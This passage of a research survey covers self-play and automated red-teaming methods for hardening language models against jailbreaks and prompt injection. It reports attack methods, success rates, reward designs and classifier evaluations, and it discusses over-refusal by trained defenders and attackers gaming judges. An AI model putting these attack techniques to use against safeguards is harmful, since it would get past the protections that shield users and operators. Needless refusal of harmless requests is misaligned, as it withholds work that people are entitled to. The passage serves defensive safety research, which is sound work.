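The harm to ordinary conversation also seems to come from planning. On a test where another model compares answers with GPT-4o's, the original Qwen2.5-14B won 36.9% of the time, self-play without planning 37.7% and self-play with planning 21.0%. The ordinary conversation examples raised the last figure to 38.1%, but they also raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 27.2% to 37.2%. Even with those examples, the four ordinary models lost about 6 to 9 points on a test of following exact instructions about format and length, while their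 scores on general-knowledge questions barely changed.

#### An outside test

A rival group, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), tested Self-RedTeam against the same kinds of attack in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, using GPT-4o as the judge. They took the published Qwen2.5-7B version and trained a Llama version themselves from the public code. The safety gains mostly held up. On WildJailbreak, attack success fell from 69.6% to 41.1% for Qwen and from 58.6% to 11.5% for Llama. But for two attack methods that revise their prompts after each failure, the success rate against Qwen fell only from 45% to 37% and from 49% to 40%. On a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online, Qwen did not improve at all, although Liu and colleagues had measured a drop from 39% to 22%.

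The side effects on Llama were also much larger in this test. It answered 72.8% of disguised harmless prompts, down from 98.8%, and its win rate in the conversation test fell from 29.9% to 13.1%. These results are closer to those Liu and colleagues report for Llama trained without the ordinary conversation examples (85.2% and 17.7%) than with them (93.6% and 21.4%). Paulus and colleagues may have trained without the examples, or Llama's results may vary a lot between runs.

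### The equilibrium argument

Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect self-play to work. Let *r* be the judge's score for a prompt and an answer, on a scale from −1 to 1. The attacker tries to lower its average and the defender tries to raise it:

$$\min_{\text{attacker}}\;\max_{\text{defender}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(\text{prompt},\text{answer})\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the prompts and answers that the two players' strategies produce. The formula has the same nested form as Mądry's adversarial training, but it does not limit what the attacker may change.

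An unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one scores 0 or more. A plain refusal scores 0, as safe but unhelpful. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. The theorem states that at such an equilibrium no prompt draws an unsafe answer, and the proof assumes the opposite and reaches a contradiction:

1. Suppose the players are at an equilibrium, but one prompt still draws an unsafe answer.
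2. An attacker that sent only this prompt would get the average score down to −1, the lowest possible.
3. At an equilibrium the attacker cannot gain by switching, so the average score must already be −1.
4. But the defender could then switch to refusing everything and score at least 0.
5. The defender would gain by switching, so this was not an equilibrium.

The proof is correct and covers every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sent. It works because the defender can always refuse a prompt, even one it doesn't understand.

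#### Refusing everything

The same feature makes the theorem weak, since it allows a useless defender. Suppose the attacker only sends requests for which refusal is the best possible answer. A defender that refuses every prompt then scores 0, and the pair is at an equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) similarly prove that, in conversations of several turns, always refusing is an optimal strategy if the game rewards only safety. They conclude that reaching an equilibrium does not show that a defender is useful.

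Self-RedTeam's actual rewards are different because they penalise refusing harmless prompts. Liu and colleagues treat this penalty as a restriction on which defenders are allowed, and write that the theorem then applies verbatim. That isn't quite right, because step 4 of the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the restriction forbids.

The argument can be repaired using the points in the reward table. Suppose some possible defender always classifies prompts as harmful or harmless exactly as the judge does. It would score +2, the maximum, on every prompt. At an equilibrium the actual defender must do at least as well, or it would gain by switching. The defender must then score +2 on every prompt, or the attacker would switch to one where the defender scored less. So the defender refuses every prompt that the judge labels harmful and gives a harmless answer to every other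 prompt.

This conclusion is better than the original theorem's, but it needs a stronger assumption. It requires a model that perfectly sorts disguised prompts, which no known model can do, whereas any model can refuse everything. Perfect sorting may be impossible even in principle if the same words could come from a user with a harmful aim or a harmless one.

#### Getting to the equilibrium

The theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They note that the defender's rate of harmless answers settled near 100% during training, and take this as a sign that training gets close. But that rate is measured against the model's own attacker, which by the tactic count used fewer than five of 35 tactics to any real extent. A high rate against one attacker does not show that the defender is near an equilibrium, where it would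 have to withstand every opponent. On WildJailbreak, between 37% and 54% of attacks still succeeded against the finished Qwen models.

#### Safe according to the judge

"Safe" in the theorem means that the judge's score is not negative. Even at a perfect equilibrium, the defender could give harmful answers that the judge fails to recognise. Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that their gains don't come merely from the model learning WildGuard's quirks. Training with another guard model, Qwen3Guard, as the judge and testing with WildGuard gave slightly better results than before. The automated attacks, which used other judges, also succeeded less often after training. However, all these judges may share some of the same mistakes.

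*TriPlay-RL* (2026) argues that no fixed judge can keep a model safe over the long term, because standards of safety are flexible and depend on context. It therefore trains the judge as a third player alongside the attacker and the defender. Unlike chess, the game then has no fixed rules for deciding who has won, because the judge also changes during training.

### Safety Self-Play

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, also train one model in both roles, but with a simpler reward and a memory of past failures. In their system, Safety Self-Play, the judge gives each answer a score *s* from 1 (a refusal or a safe redirection) to 5 (full help with the harmful goal). The rewards are

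$$r^{\text{att}}=\frac{s-1}{4},\qquad r^{\text{def}}=\frac{5-s}{4}=1-r^{\text{att}}$$

and the model's overall objective, before the memory is added, is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\, r^{\text{att}}+r^{\text{def}}\big]$$

where *λ* sets the weight of attacking relative to defending. Wang and colleagues give no value for it.

The system can learn to attack only if each reward in the formula affects just the text written in its own role, with *λ* controlling how strongly the attacker's reward counts. Maximising the formula as a single target would not teach it to attack, because the two rewards always add up to 1. With *λ* = 1, the total would be the same in every round, and with a smaller *λ*, it would be highest when the attacker always fails.

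#### A round with invented scores

Suppose the model, as attacker, writes a jailbreak for some harmful goal. As defender, it gives a mostly harmful answer, and the judge scores it 4. The attacker's reward is 0.75 and the defender's is 0.25. If recent attacks have averaged 0.40 and recent answers 0.60, then the attack did better than usual by 0.35 and the answer did worse by the same amount. With these averages as the comparison, the update to the weights *θ* is proportional to

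$$\lambda\,(+0.35)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\text{attack})\;+\;(-0.35)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\text{answer})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model writes a given text, and each *∇* term is the direction to move the weights to make that text more likely. The first part makes the attack more likely, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely.

The two parts need not conflict, because the model gets different instructions in each role and some weights may matter only under one set. But suppose a weight makes the model more willing to go along with harmful requests in general and affects both texts equally. The attacker's part raises this weight by 0.35*λ* units, and the defender's part lowers it by 0.35. With *λ* = 1, the round leaves the weight unchanged. With *λ* = 0.5, the net change is −0.175, so the model becomes less willing to help in either role, and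 after enough such rounds the attacker might start to refuse. With *λ* = 2, the net change is +0.35, and the defender becomes easier to jailbreak.

#### Replaying failures

Wang and colleagues found that without a memory, the two rewards oscillated around 0.5 with no lasting improvement. Each role kept adapting to the latest version of the other and forgetting what it had learned earlier. They therefore store failures in a pool to try again. If the attacker's reward is below 0.5, the harmful goal goes into the pool, and if the defender's reward is below 0.5, the jailbreak goes in. In the invented round, the defender's reward of 0.25 would send the jailbreak to the pool. Since the rewards add up to 1, every round adds exactly one item unless the score is 3, which gives each role 0.5.

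The system then replays the items with the highest priority, calculated as

$$(1-\bar r_i)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward for item *i*, $n_i$ is the number of times the system has replayed it, *N* is the number of items in the pool and *c* is √2. The first term favours bad failures and the second favours neglected ones. Once the model scores 0.5 or more on an item, the system removes it.

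Each of the two pools levelled off at about 80 items. At that size, an item that has never been replayed always has a priority above 3.4, while even the worst failure drops to about 3.1 after one replay. So the system replays every stored failure once before repeating any, and severity mainly affects later replays. Choosing items by priority helped more than the memory alone. Averaged over four models and six attack methods, attack success was 6.4% without the memory, 5.5% with a memory that picks items at random and 4.0% with the full system.

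#### Results and over-refusal

The table gives the average attack success rate over the six methods. The fourth column is for a version of the system that uses two separate models instead of one. MMLU is the general-knowledge exam.

| Model | No defence | Safety Self-Play | Two separate models | Over-refusal after training | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 2.0% | 6.2% | 25.3% | 79.5 → 72.6 |
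| Llama3-8B | 68.4% | 2.1% | 5.9% | 24.6% | 73.0 → 69.4 |
| Mistral3-8B | 74.9% | 5.3% | 8.0% | 24.1% | 83.1 → 75.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 81.3% | 6.5% | 11.3% | not reported | not reported |

(For Vicuna, the paper gives two different success rates for one attack, 5.1% and 10.1%. The table uses the higher.)

These attack success rates are far lower than Self-RedTeam's, but the two systems faced different attacks and judges. Wang and colleagues also used the same 1-to-5 scoring method for training and testing, so it is hard to tell whether the model became safer or only learned to score well.

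The larger problem is that Safety Self-Play trains on 5,000 harmful goals and no harmless requests. A defender that refused everything would earn the full reward in every round, and the equilibrium theorem allows this useless solution. The trained models refused about a quarter of the prompts in OR-Bench, a collection of safe requests that models tend to refuse. This was the lowest rate among the five defences compared, and the highest was 36%. But Wang and colleagues do not report how often the undefended models refuse the same prompts, so the training could have added anywhere from nothing to 25 points to the refusal rate. The drop of 4 to 8 points on MMLU is another sign that the training made the models less useful, especially as Self-RedTeam left MMLU scores almost unchanged.

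### Can one set of weights do both jobs?

Paulus and colleagues train the attacker and the defender as separate models in a system called AdvGame, and argue that sharing weights between them is a mistake. They say the two roles have opposed objectives, so training a shared model for one role interferes with the other and makes the attacks weaker and less varied. The attacker can also learn to refuse to attack, which would leave the defender with nothing to learn from. In a footnote they add that any model able to write harmful attacks under the right prompt must be unsafe as a defender.

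Liu and colleagues did see attackers refuse. In samples of 3,000 to 5,000 attacks, the attacker refused 25.3% of the time with Llama, and at most 0.11% of the time with any of the three Qwen models. They put this down to Llama's general tendency to refuse too much, and they have a point. Paulus and colleagues ran into the same refusals with Llama and used an abliterated Llama as their separate attacker, so having two models does not by itself solve the problem. (For GPT-Red, OpenAI also started the attacker from a model trained only to be helpful.)

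But results from the abliterated Llama suggest that leakage happens too. Before training, it resisted only 1.4% of the harmful requests in one test. After self-play, its attacker refused 7.2% of the time. The defender's training is the obvious source of these refusals, and Liu and colleagues say that Llama's safety behaviour can "leak" into the attacker through the shared weights. The defender still improved, but rounds are wasted when the attacker refuses, which may be one reason why self-play improved the ordinary Llama so little beyond defender-only training.

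The evidence on the strength and variety of attacks favours sharing weights. Self-RedTeam's attacks were more varied than those of an attacker trained alone. The attacker from Safety Self-Play, trained on Qwen2.5-7B, succeeded on 59% of requests to GPT-4o and 31.5% to Claude 3.5, about the same as the 57.5% and 32% for Jailbreak-R1, a dedicated attacker. Those targets are now old, but the comparison still shows that a model can learn to defend without losing its ability to attack. The same training also produced a defender that failed on about 2% of attacks, which partly answers the footnote. Whether a model that can still write attacks is safe to release is a separate question about misuse.

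The fourth column of the Safety Self-Play table gives the most direct test of sharing. When Wang and colleagues split the model in two and kept the rest of the system, the attack success rate rose in all 24 combinations of model and attack, from 4.0% to 7.8% on average. But they do not report over-refusal for the two-model version. In the invented round with *λ* = 0.5, sharing made the model less willing to help in both roles. Such a model would resist more attacks and refuse more harmless requests, which could explain part of the extra safety. Liu and colleagues trained no two-model version, and the variant of AdvGame closest to Self-RedTeam changes the reward as well as the sharing, so neither paper can show whether it does.

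Liu and colleagues use one model because two would need twice the memory, and because a model that attacks itself is trained to find its own weaknesses. A separate attacker might teach the defender to handle only the kinds of attack it tends to write.

Paulus and colleagues also object to the zero-sum reward itself. If the attacker wins whenever the defender loses, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. Self-RedTeam is partly open to this problem. Gibberish in reply to a harmful prompt would probably count as harmless but not as a refusal, giving both players 0. For the attacker, that is better than the −2 it gets for a refusal but worse than the +2 it gets for a harmful answer, so it would gain from eliciting gibberish only when it could not get a harmful answer.

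La Malfa and colleagues have the attacker and defender share only some of their weights. Both roles use the same frozen model, but each trains its own adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to that model. The roles therefore share most of their knowledge but learn separately, and self-play still made both stronger in their tests. Liu and Jaques worked on both this system and Self-RedTeam.

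## Training or running the attacker as a separate model

A developer who gives the attacker its own weights can choose a different model for each role. The attacker can be larger than the defender, or can be a model that writes attacks the defender would refuse to write. It can also train against several defenders and remain in use after their training ends. Paulus and colleagues argue that shared weights make attacks weaker, and they built the closest counterpart to Self-RedTeam with separate models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since used separate attackers on the models they sell.

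### AdvGame

AdvGame, which Paulus and colleagues first released in December 2025, trains an attacker and a defender at the same time. The defender should give full help on a harmless seed and deflect a harmful one, which means withholding the harmful part and offering safe information on a related subject. The attacker earns a reward only when the defender helps with a harmful seed or deflects a harmless one. This rule stops the attacker from gaining by eliciting gibberish, which earns nothing for either player. The game is not zero-sum because both players can do badly in the same round.

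A round has four steps:

1. The attacker receives a seed, along with a label that marks it as harmful or harmless, and rewrites it in two different ways.
2. The defender answers each rewrite twice.
3. A judge picks the better answer to each rewrite, and the defender learns from the two pairs.
4. The judge compares the two rewrites by the better answer that each one drew, and the attacker learns from this pair.

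An attack therefore has to work even on the defender's better attempt. The judge, a general model with 32 or 70 billion parameters, also checks that each rewrite keeps the meaning of its seed, and a rewrite that changes the meaning loses to one that keeps it. Because the judge is given the seed, it doesn't have to infer the harmful request from the disguised prompt, as Self-RedTeam's judge does.

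#### Comparisons instead of scores

Paulus and colleagues use comparisons because language models are poor at giving consistent scores. Nobody can check whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4 for harmfulness, a judge may use the scale differently for different subjects, and a model in training can exploit the inconsistencies. Choosing the safer of two answers is easier. For one pair, the defender's loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

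$$\ell=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\,\pi_\theta(y_l)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ the losing one, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference model that it should stay close to. The function *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *β* is 0.1. While the two models are identical, the fraction is 1 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose the reference model finds both answers equally likely and training makes the winner 100 times likelier than the loser. The loss then falls to 0.49. The attacker's loss has the same form, with prompts in place of answers.

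The system also generates its training text with a running average of recent versions of each model, which smooths out sudden changes.

Paulus and colleagues also show that penalizing each player for drifting from a reference model gives the game exactly one equilibrium, because each player then has a single best strategy. But at that equilibrium the defender's answer can depend on the seed and its label, while a real defender sees only the rewritten prompt. Resisting a jailbreak is hard mainly because the defender has to work out the hidden intent, so the theorem is a poor guide to how safe a trained defender will be.

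#### Safety and usefulness

The table compares the original models, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, with GPT-4o as the judge for the fixed collections. The first six rows give attack success rates. In the last two rows, higher is better.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: original / Self-RedTeam / AdvGame | Llama-3.1-8B: original / Self-RedTeam / AdvGame |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% / 41.1% / 8.5% | 58.6% / 11.5% / 6.4% |
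| HarmBench jailbreaks | 31.6% / 16.8% / 4.7% | 25.0% / 14.9% / 7.4% |
| Jailbreaks that people shared online | 36.3% / 36.3% / 10.3% | 49.3% / 32.3% / 42.0% |
| PAIR, which revises after each failure | 45.0% / 37.2% / 7.2% | 42.5% / 23.7% / 9.1% |
| TAP, which revises along several branches | 48.8% / 40.3% / 10.0% | 49.0% / 34.5% / 12.8% |
| GCG, which searches for unreadable strings | 61.6% / 23.4% / 25.3% | 42.8% / 25.3% / 24.4% |
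| Disguised harmless prompts answered | 100% / 98.4% / 94.4% | 98.8% / 72.8% / 69.9% |
| Score in a hard conversation test | 55.5 / 52.2 / 61.3 | 33.6 / 13.6 / 41.0 |

AdvGame's large gains are on attacks written in ordinary language, including the two that revise their prompts. It has no clear lead on unreadable strings, which Paulus and colleagues leave to filters that flag improbable text. After AdvGame training, Llama still failed on 42% of the jailbreaks that people had shared online, a higher rate than after Self-RedTeam training.

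AdvGame preserved the models' conversational ability, whereas Self-RedTeam had badly damaged Llama's. However, the AdvGame version of Llama refused about 30% of disguised harmless prompts, even more than the Self-RedTeam version, but it answered slightly more of the harmless prompts in another collection than the original model did. It seems to have become more likely to refuse prompts that look like jailbreaks, which probably explains some of its safety on WildJailbreak.

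#### How much comes from separate weights

Paulus and colleagues also took AdvGame apart, using Qwen. These are attack success rates.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Shared online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No running average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
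| Scores fed directly into reinforcement learning | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |

The version in the fifth row is the closest to Self-RedTeam, though it has separate weights and a new attacker reward. It beats Self-RedTeam by 19 points on WildJailbreak but by only 2 and 5 points on the other two collections. Without the running average, AdvGame does worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three. Most of AdvGame's advantage therefore seems to come from comparing answers and from steadier training, and a system with shared weights could probably use both.

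Training the attacker helped less than either. A defender trained against an attacker that never improved still had a 5.1% failure rate on HarmBench, though the gap was wider on WildJailbreak.

Separate weights give the developer an attacker that can run on its own. With ten attempts per request and no feedback from the target, AdvGame's attacker jailbroke the original Qwen on 55.6% of requests, more often than either of the methods that revise their prompts. It jailbroke the AdvGame defender on 11.3%, but that defender had trained against it.

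### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, which applies the same idea at the scale of a commercial model. It mainly targets prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The user is not the attacker, so refusing to continue is also a failure. The model has to ignore the hidden instructions and finish the user's task.

#### A training round

In each round, the system picks a defender and an ordinary task, such as searching the web, handling email or fixing code. Most of these tasks are ones OpenAI already uses to train its models' general abilities. The system then picks a place where an outsider could plausibly have planted text, and finally a goal for the attacker, such as extracting private data.

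The attacker then drafts an attack in a file and tries it on the defender through a tool, which returns what the defender did, often with the probabilities of the words it produced and comments from judge models. The attacker revises the file until it settles on a final version or runs out of time. The system discards the trial runs and counts only the final attack.

OpenAI tested how much revising helps an untrained attacker, a model without the usual refusals. For the same number of queries, successive revisions broke the defender more often than independent attempts did, and the gap widened with more queries. However, the attacker's tool for testing drafts showed it the defender's word probabilities and a judge's comments, which few outsiders attacking a product would see.

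Next, the system checks that a real outsider could have made the attack. GPT-Red may change one tool result or a small set of unprotected files, sometimes within limits on format and length. Code and language models enforce these rules, and an invalid attack earns zero. Without this check, GPT-Red might win most easily by tampering with something that only the user or the developer controls.

Finally, the system inserts the attack, lets the defender continue from that point and assigns rewards, which are usually asymmetric. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the hidden goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and completes the user's task. Neither gains if the defender ignores the hidden instruction but abandons the task. Like AdvGame's rewards, this removes the attacker's incentive to make the defender useless. It also gives the defender a reason not to abandon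 the task at the first suspicious sentence.

Jailbreaks are a smaller part of the training and have a different reward. A scoring guide measures how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful one possible. The attacker tries to raise that score and the defender tries to lower it, so this part of the game is again close to zero-sum. One extra filter rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for something like a translation, and another rejects prompts that do not resemble a plausible conversation.

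#### Many defenders at once

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as attackers trained against one fixed target have done since 2022. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against a population of defenders that resist different kinds of attack. If no single trick works on all of them, the attacker has to use its trial queries to find each one's weaknesses.

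OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed the attacks found for one defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor them to its opponent. When OpenAI trained the attacker against a fixed defender, it beat that defender but did worse on others. In self-play, later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker was not just forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones.

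The defenders improved as well. In a smaller experiment, OpenAI trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a prompted model, a prompted model with trial queries, and a model learning through self-play. The self-play attacker produced the most robust defenders in the least time. AdvGame's ablation gave a similar result, though a fixed attacker came close to the learning one on one of the three collections.

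GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and the population included past OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5. The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and OpenAI calls it the largest published safety training run.

#### Comparison with human red-teamers

OpenAI took scenarios from a public prompt injection competition held in late 2025 and had its models replace the human-written attacks with new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, given one attempt and no trial queries, did about as well as the human competitors. With trial queries it did considerably better, and GPT-Red did best by a wide margin.

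GPT-Red probably had an advantage over the competitors, because the target was an OpenAI model and GPT-Red had trained against a range of OpenAI models. OpenAI also notes that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. This test could not measure that skill because the competition had already fixed the scenarios.

Two other tests differed more from GPT-Red's training. In the first, it attacked an AI system that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, and it achieved all three of its goals: cutting a price, ordering a costly item to sell for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. The second test used ten data theft scenarios against a coding agent. GPT-Red matched GPT-5.5, which lacked GPT-Red's training, on the easy scenarios and kept making progress on the harder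 ones, where GPT-5.5 stalled.

#### What GPT-5.6 resists

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a model meant for release. Weaker predecessors of GPT-Red had contributed attacks to the training of each production model since GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI sorted one set of attacks by strength, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out whole datasets and the entire domain of agentic coding.

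The results depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.6 withstood every human attack from the 2025 competition; the one apparent success was a grading error. This was the easiest test because the attacks were fixed and older than the model. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, using trial queries against GPT-5.6, under 4% of attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9% of one class of GPT-Red's direct attacks, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. The two models are several releases apart, so training on GPT-Red's attacks is not the only difference between them.

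GPT-5.6's success rate at resisting attacks on the held-out attacks, datasets and domains ranged from just over 50% to at most 89%, depending on the category. Some of the apparent failures come from ambiguous tasks and grading errors. OpenAI tested the model without the other protections used in its products, and it describes robustness as "far from solved".

These figures are about prompt injection. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and image-based attacks. The figures are good evidence that a separately trained attacker can harden a large model, but weak evidence about how well GPT-5.6 resists a user who wants a harmful answer.

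### When a stronger attacker makes worse training data

Researchers who train a defender on an attacker's successes usually assume that an attacker with a higher success rate has found more weaknesses and so supplies better training data. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *PIPETTE*, also for prompt injection. They used two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which learn by reinforcement learning to break a frozen model. They ran both on 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task, and saved every attack that worked.

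They then trained the broken model on the saved attacks in two ways. In one, the model learned to copy the actions it had taken when no attack was present. In the other, it practised on the attacked tasks and was rewarded for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. The test used 40 pairs from a different benchmark and three attack methods not used in training. The table gives the success rate of whichever method did best. Its last column is for an attacker that He and colleagues built themselves.

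| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task pairs broken while collecting attacks** | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.4% | 68.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2% | 27.3% | 41.1% |
| **Attack success after training on them** | | | |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
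| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |

PISmith broke more task pairs than RL-Hammer on both models, but its attacks produced the less robust defender in three of the four settings. There were only 40 test pairs, so each is worth 2.5 points. In three of the four settings, the results for the two attackers differ by one or two pairs, which could easily be chance. In the fourth, they differ by eight pairs (27.5% against 47.5%). This is reason to doubt that doubling an attacker's success rate necessarily helps the defender, but not enough to conclude that it usually hurts.

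#### Rewarding new strategies

He et al. blame repetition. An attacker earns as much for reusing a known strategy on a new task as for finding a new strategy, so its collection can grow without becoming more varied. RL-Hammer and PISmith include features meant to encourage variety, but these are based on wording, so an attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing the same idea.

To measure how varied the attack strategies were, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, and condensed the descriptions into a short list of basic strategies. Another model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from a different source. The score for RL-Hammer's list levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama, and the score for PISmith's list stopped improving after the first two updates.

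PIPETTE's attacker earns an additional reward based on this measure:

$$r_{\text{cov}}=\Phi\,(1-\mathrm{ES})$$

Here *Φ* is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed, and ES is how well the existing list explains the attack. A successful attack with an ES of 0.9 adds 0.1, and one with an ES of 0.1 adds 0.9. A failed attack adds nothing, however original it is. The system keeps old strategies on the list as it adds new ones, so the attacker does not benefit from returning to an earlier idea.

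With this reward, the scores reached about 0.60 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, and defenders trained on the attacks were the most robust in all four settings. But PIPETTE's attacker also broke the most task pairs and collected the most attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the robustness came from the variety of the attacks rather than their success or number.

#### The cost to usefulness

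Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of 97 ordinary tasks with no attack present, and Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2%. Standard training on the attacks lowered the completion rate in every case.

| Source of the attacks | Qwen3-4B: copying / reinforcement learning | Llama-3.1-8B: copying / reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 49.5% / 54.6% | 15.5% / 29.9% |
| PISmith | 53.6% / 60.8% | 16.5% / 25.8% |
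| PIPETTE's attacker | 58.8% / 59.8% | 29.9% / 35.1% |

Copying produced the safest but least useful defenders. After copying on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama completed fewer than one in six ordinary tasks. Some of the apparent robustness may come from this inability to complete tasks, since a model that completes so few is also hard to hijack.

Reinforcement learning did less damage but did not remove it. He and colleagues suspect that its reward is too coarse, because one score covers the whole task. A defender that ignores the attack but stops early gets the same zero as one that obeys the attacker. Their own training method therefore gives credit word by word. During training, the developer knows exactly which text is the attack, so the system can ask how likely the model would be to write each word *y* if someone had warned it, and how likely if someone had told it to obey:

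$$r(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid\text{told to ignore the attack})}{\pi(y\mid\text{told to follow the attack})}$$

A word twice as likely after the warning as after the order to obey scores +0.69, and one half as likely scores −0.69. The method also trains the model to check, before it acts, whether the material contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. The resulting defenders completed 65.0% and 41.2% of the ordinary tasks, one to three tasks more than before training.

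The full system also resisted attacks that adapt to the defender. Against the stronger of two search methods, the attack success rate fell from 70% to 5% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. During these attacks, Qwen3.6-27B completed 90% of users' tasks, down from 97.5%. The model that wrote the attacks had only 4 billion parameters and no instructions tailored to the defence, so an attacker as strong as GPT-Red might do much better.

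### Anvil

Anthropic's Anvil, published in November 2026, runs many independent copies of Claude against a target Claude model and the classifiers that guard it, with no self-play training. Each copy reads the responses and plans its next attempt, and researchers can supply starting ideas. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量,就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's technical post, Anvil breaks safeguards more often when it uses a more capable Claude model. Its attacks therefore improve with each new model, without a special training run.

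#### Comparison with human testers

Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, internal red teaming that produced more substantial findings overall than its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find jailbreaks. It declared the goal met in October 2026. It had compared its automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, using eight test questions on each of three generations of classifier. The system found a more serious jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

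Some of those wins were easy. 智东西 reports that in one of the bounties, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a serious jailbreak for only one of the eight questions, with weaker ones for three others. Any jailbreak for the remaining four would have beaten them. But Anvil's findings were also more serious on average for the same number of requests, and its jailbreaks that work across many questions beat the best two that people had submitted.

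People still found more kinds of attack than Anvil did. Claude sorted samples from both into 54 kinds, of which 30 were found by both, 18 only by people and 6 only by Anvil. Anvil usually did better with the shared kinds, and the kinds that only people found tended to score lower, so the wider range doesn't show that the human testers were stronger. But a defence tuned only on Anvil's attacks would miss some of what people try, which is the problem that He and colleagues describe.

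Anthropic also tried Anvil on hacking tasks, where the target has to carry out an attack in a simulated environment without setting off the classifiers. Outside experts tested 22 combinations of task and model and reported breaking 11, but in nine of those they had help from a model with weaker safeguards or none. Anvil broke all 24 combinations in the set, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to first succeed on each. The safeguards still increased the number of messages needed by up to 28 times.

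#### Measuring better classifiers

Anthropic also used Anvil to improve a different set of classifiers, which stop users from extracting the private reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. It measures these classifiers by how many requests Anvil needs before half of its test sessions produce a substantial leak. Between early and current versions of the classifiers, 智东西 reports, that number rose from 2,631 to 9,003 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Claude Fable 5.1. To compare versions faster, Anthropic built a library of 79 sessions that pair a task with an approach that had worked before. This cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours without changing how the versions ranked.

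In one campaign, human experts sent about 102,200 requests before their first substantial leak, while Anvil needed 435. The timing of a first success is partly luck, but by the same number of requests Anvil had also broken at least 38 of the 76 tasks. The human experts' and Anvil's worst leaks were about equally serious.

Anthropic used three checks to see whether the better scores meant better protection:

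- **Replayed attacks.** It sent a fixed set of old attacks to each new version. The share that the classifiers missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%.
- **Live attacks.** Anvil adjusted its attempts to each version, which produced the rise in requests described above.
- **Real traffic.** Anthropic counted how often actual users' attempts to extract the reasoning succeeded. The rate fell from 18.6% to 8.1% for Claude Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero for Fable 5.1.

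The classifiers look almost perfect against replayed attacks, where the miss rate fell nearly eighty-fold, but an attacker that could adapt needed only three to three and a half times as many requests. The traffic figures are the most direct evidence of protection, although Anthropic changed other defences over the same period and does not credit the whole improvement to Anvil.

#### An agent that repairs the defence

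In Anvil, the agent looks for weaknesses and people decide how to fix them. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, a small experiment inspired by Anvil, Skye and Eam (2026) had an agent do the repairs too. They asked OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol to restore the safety of an abliterated copy of Google's open model Gemma 4 12B. Over 12 hours, the agent wrote training examples, trained new versions and compared their scores on a set of development questions.

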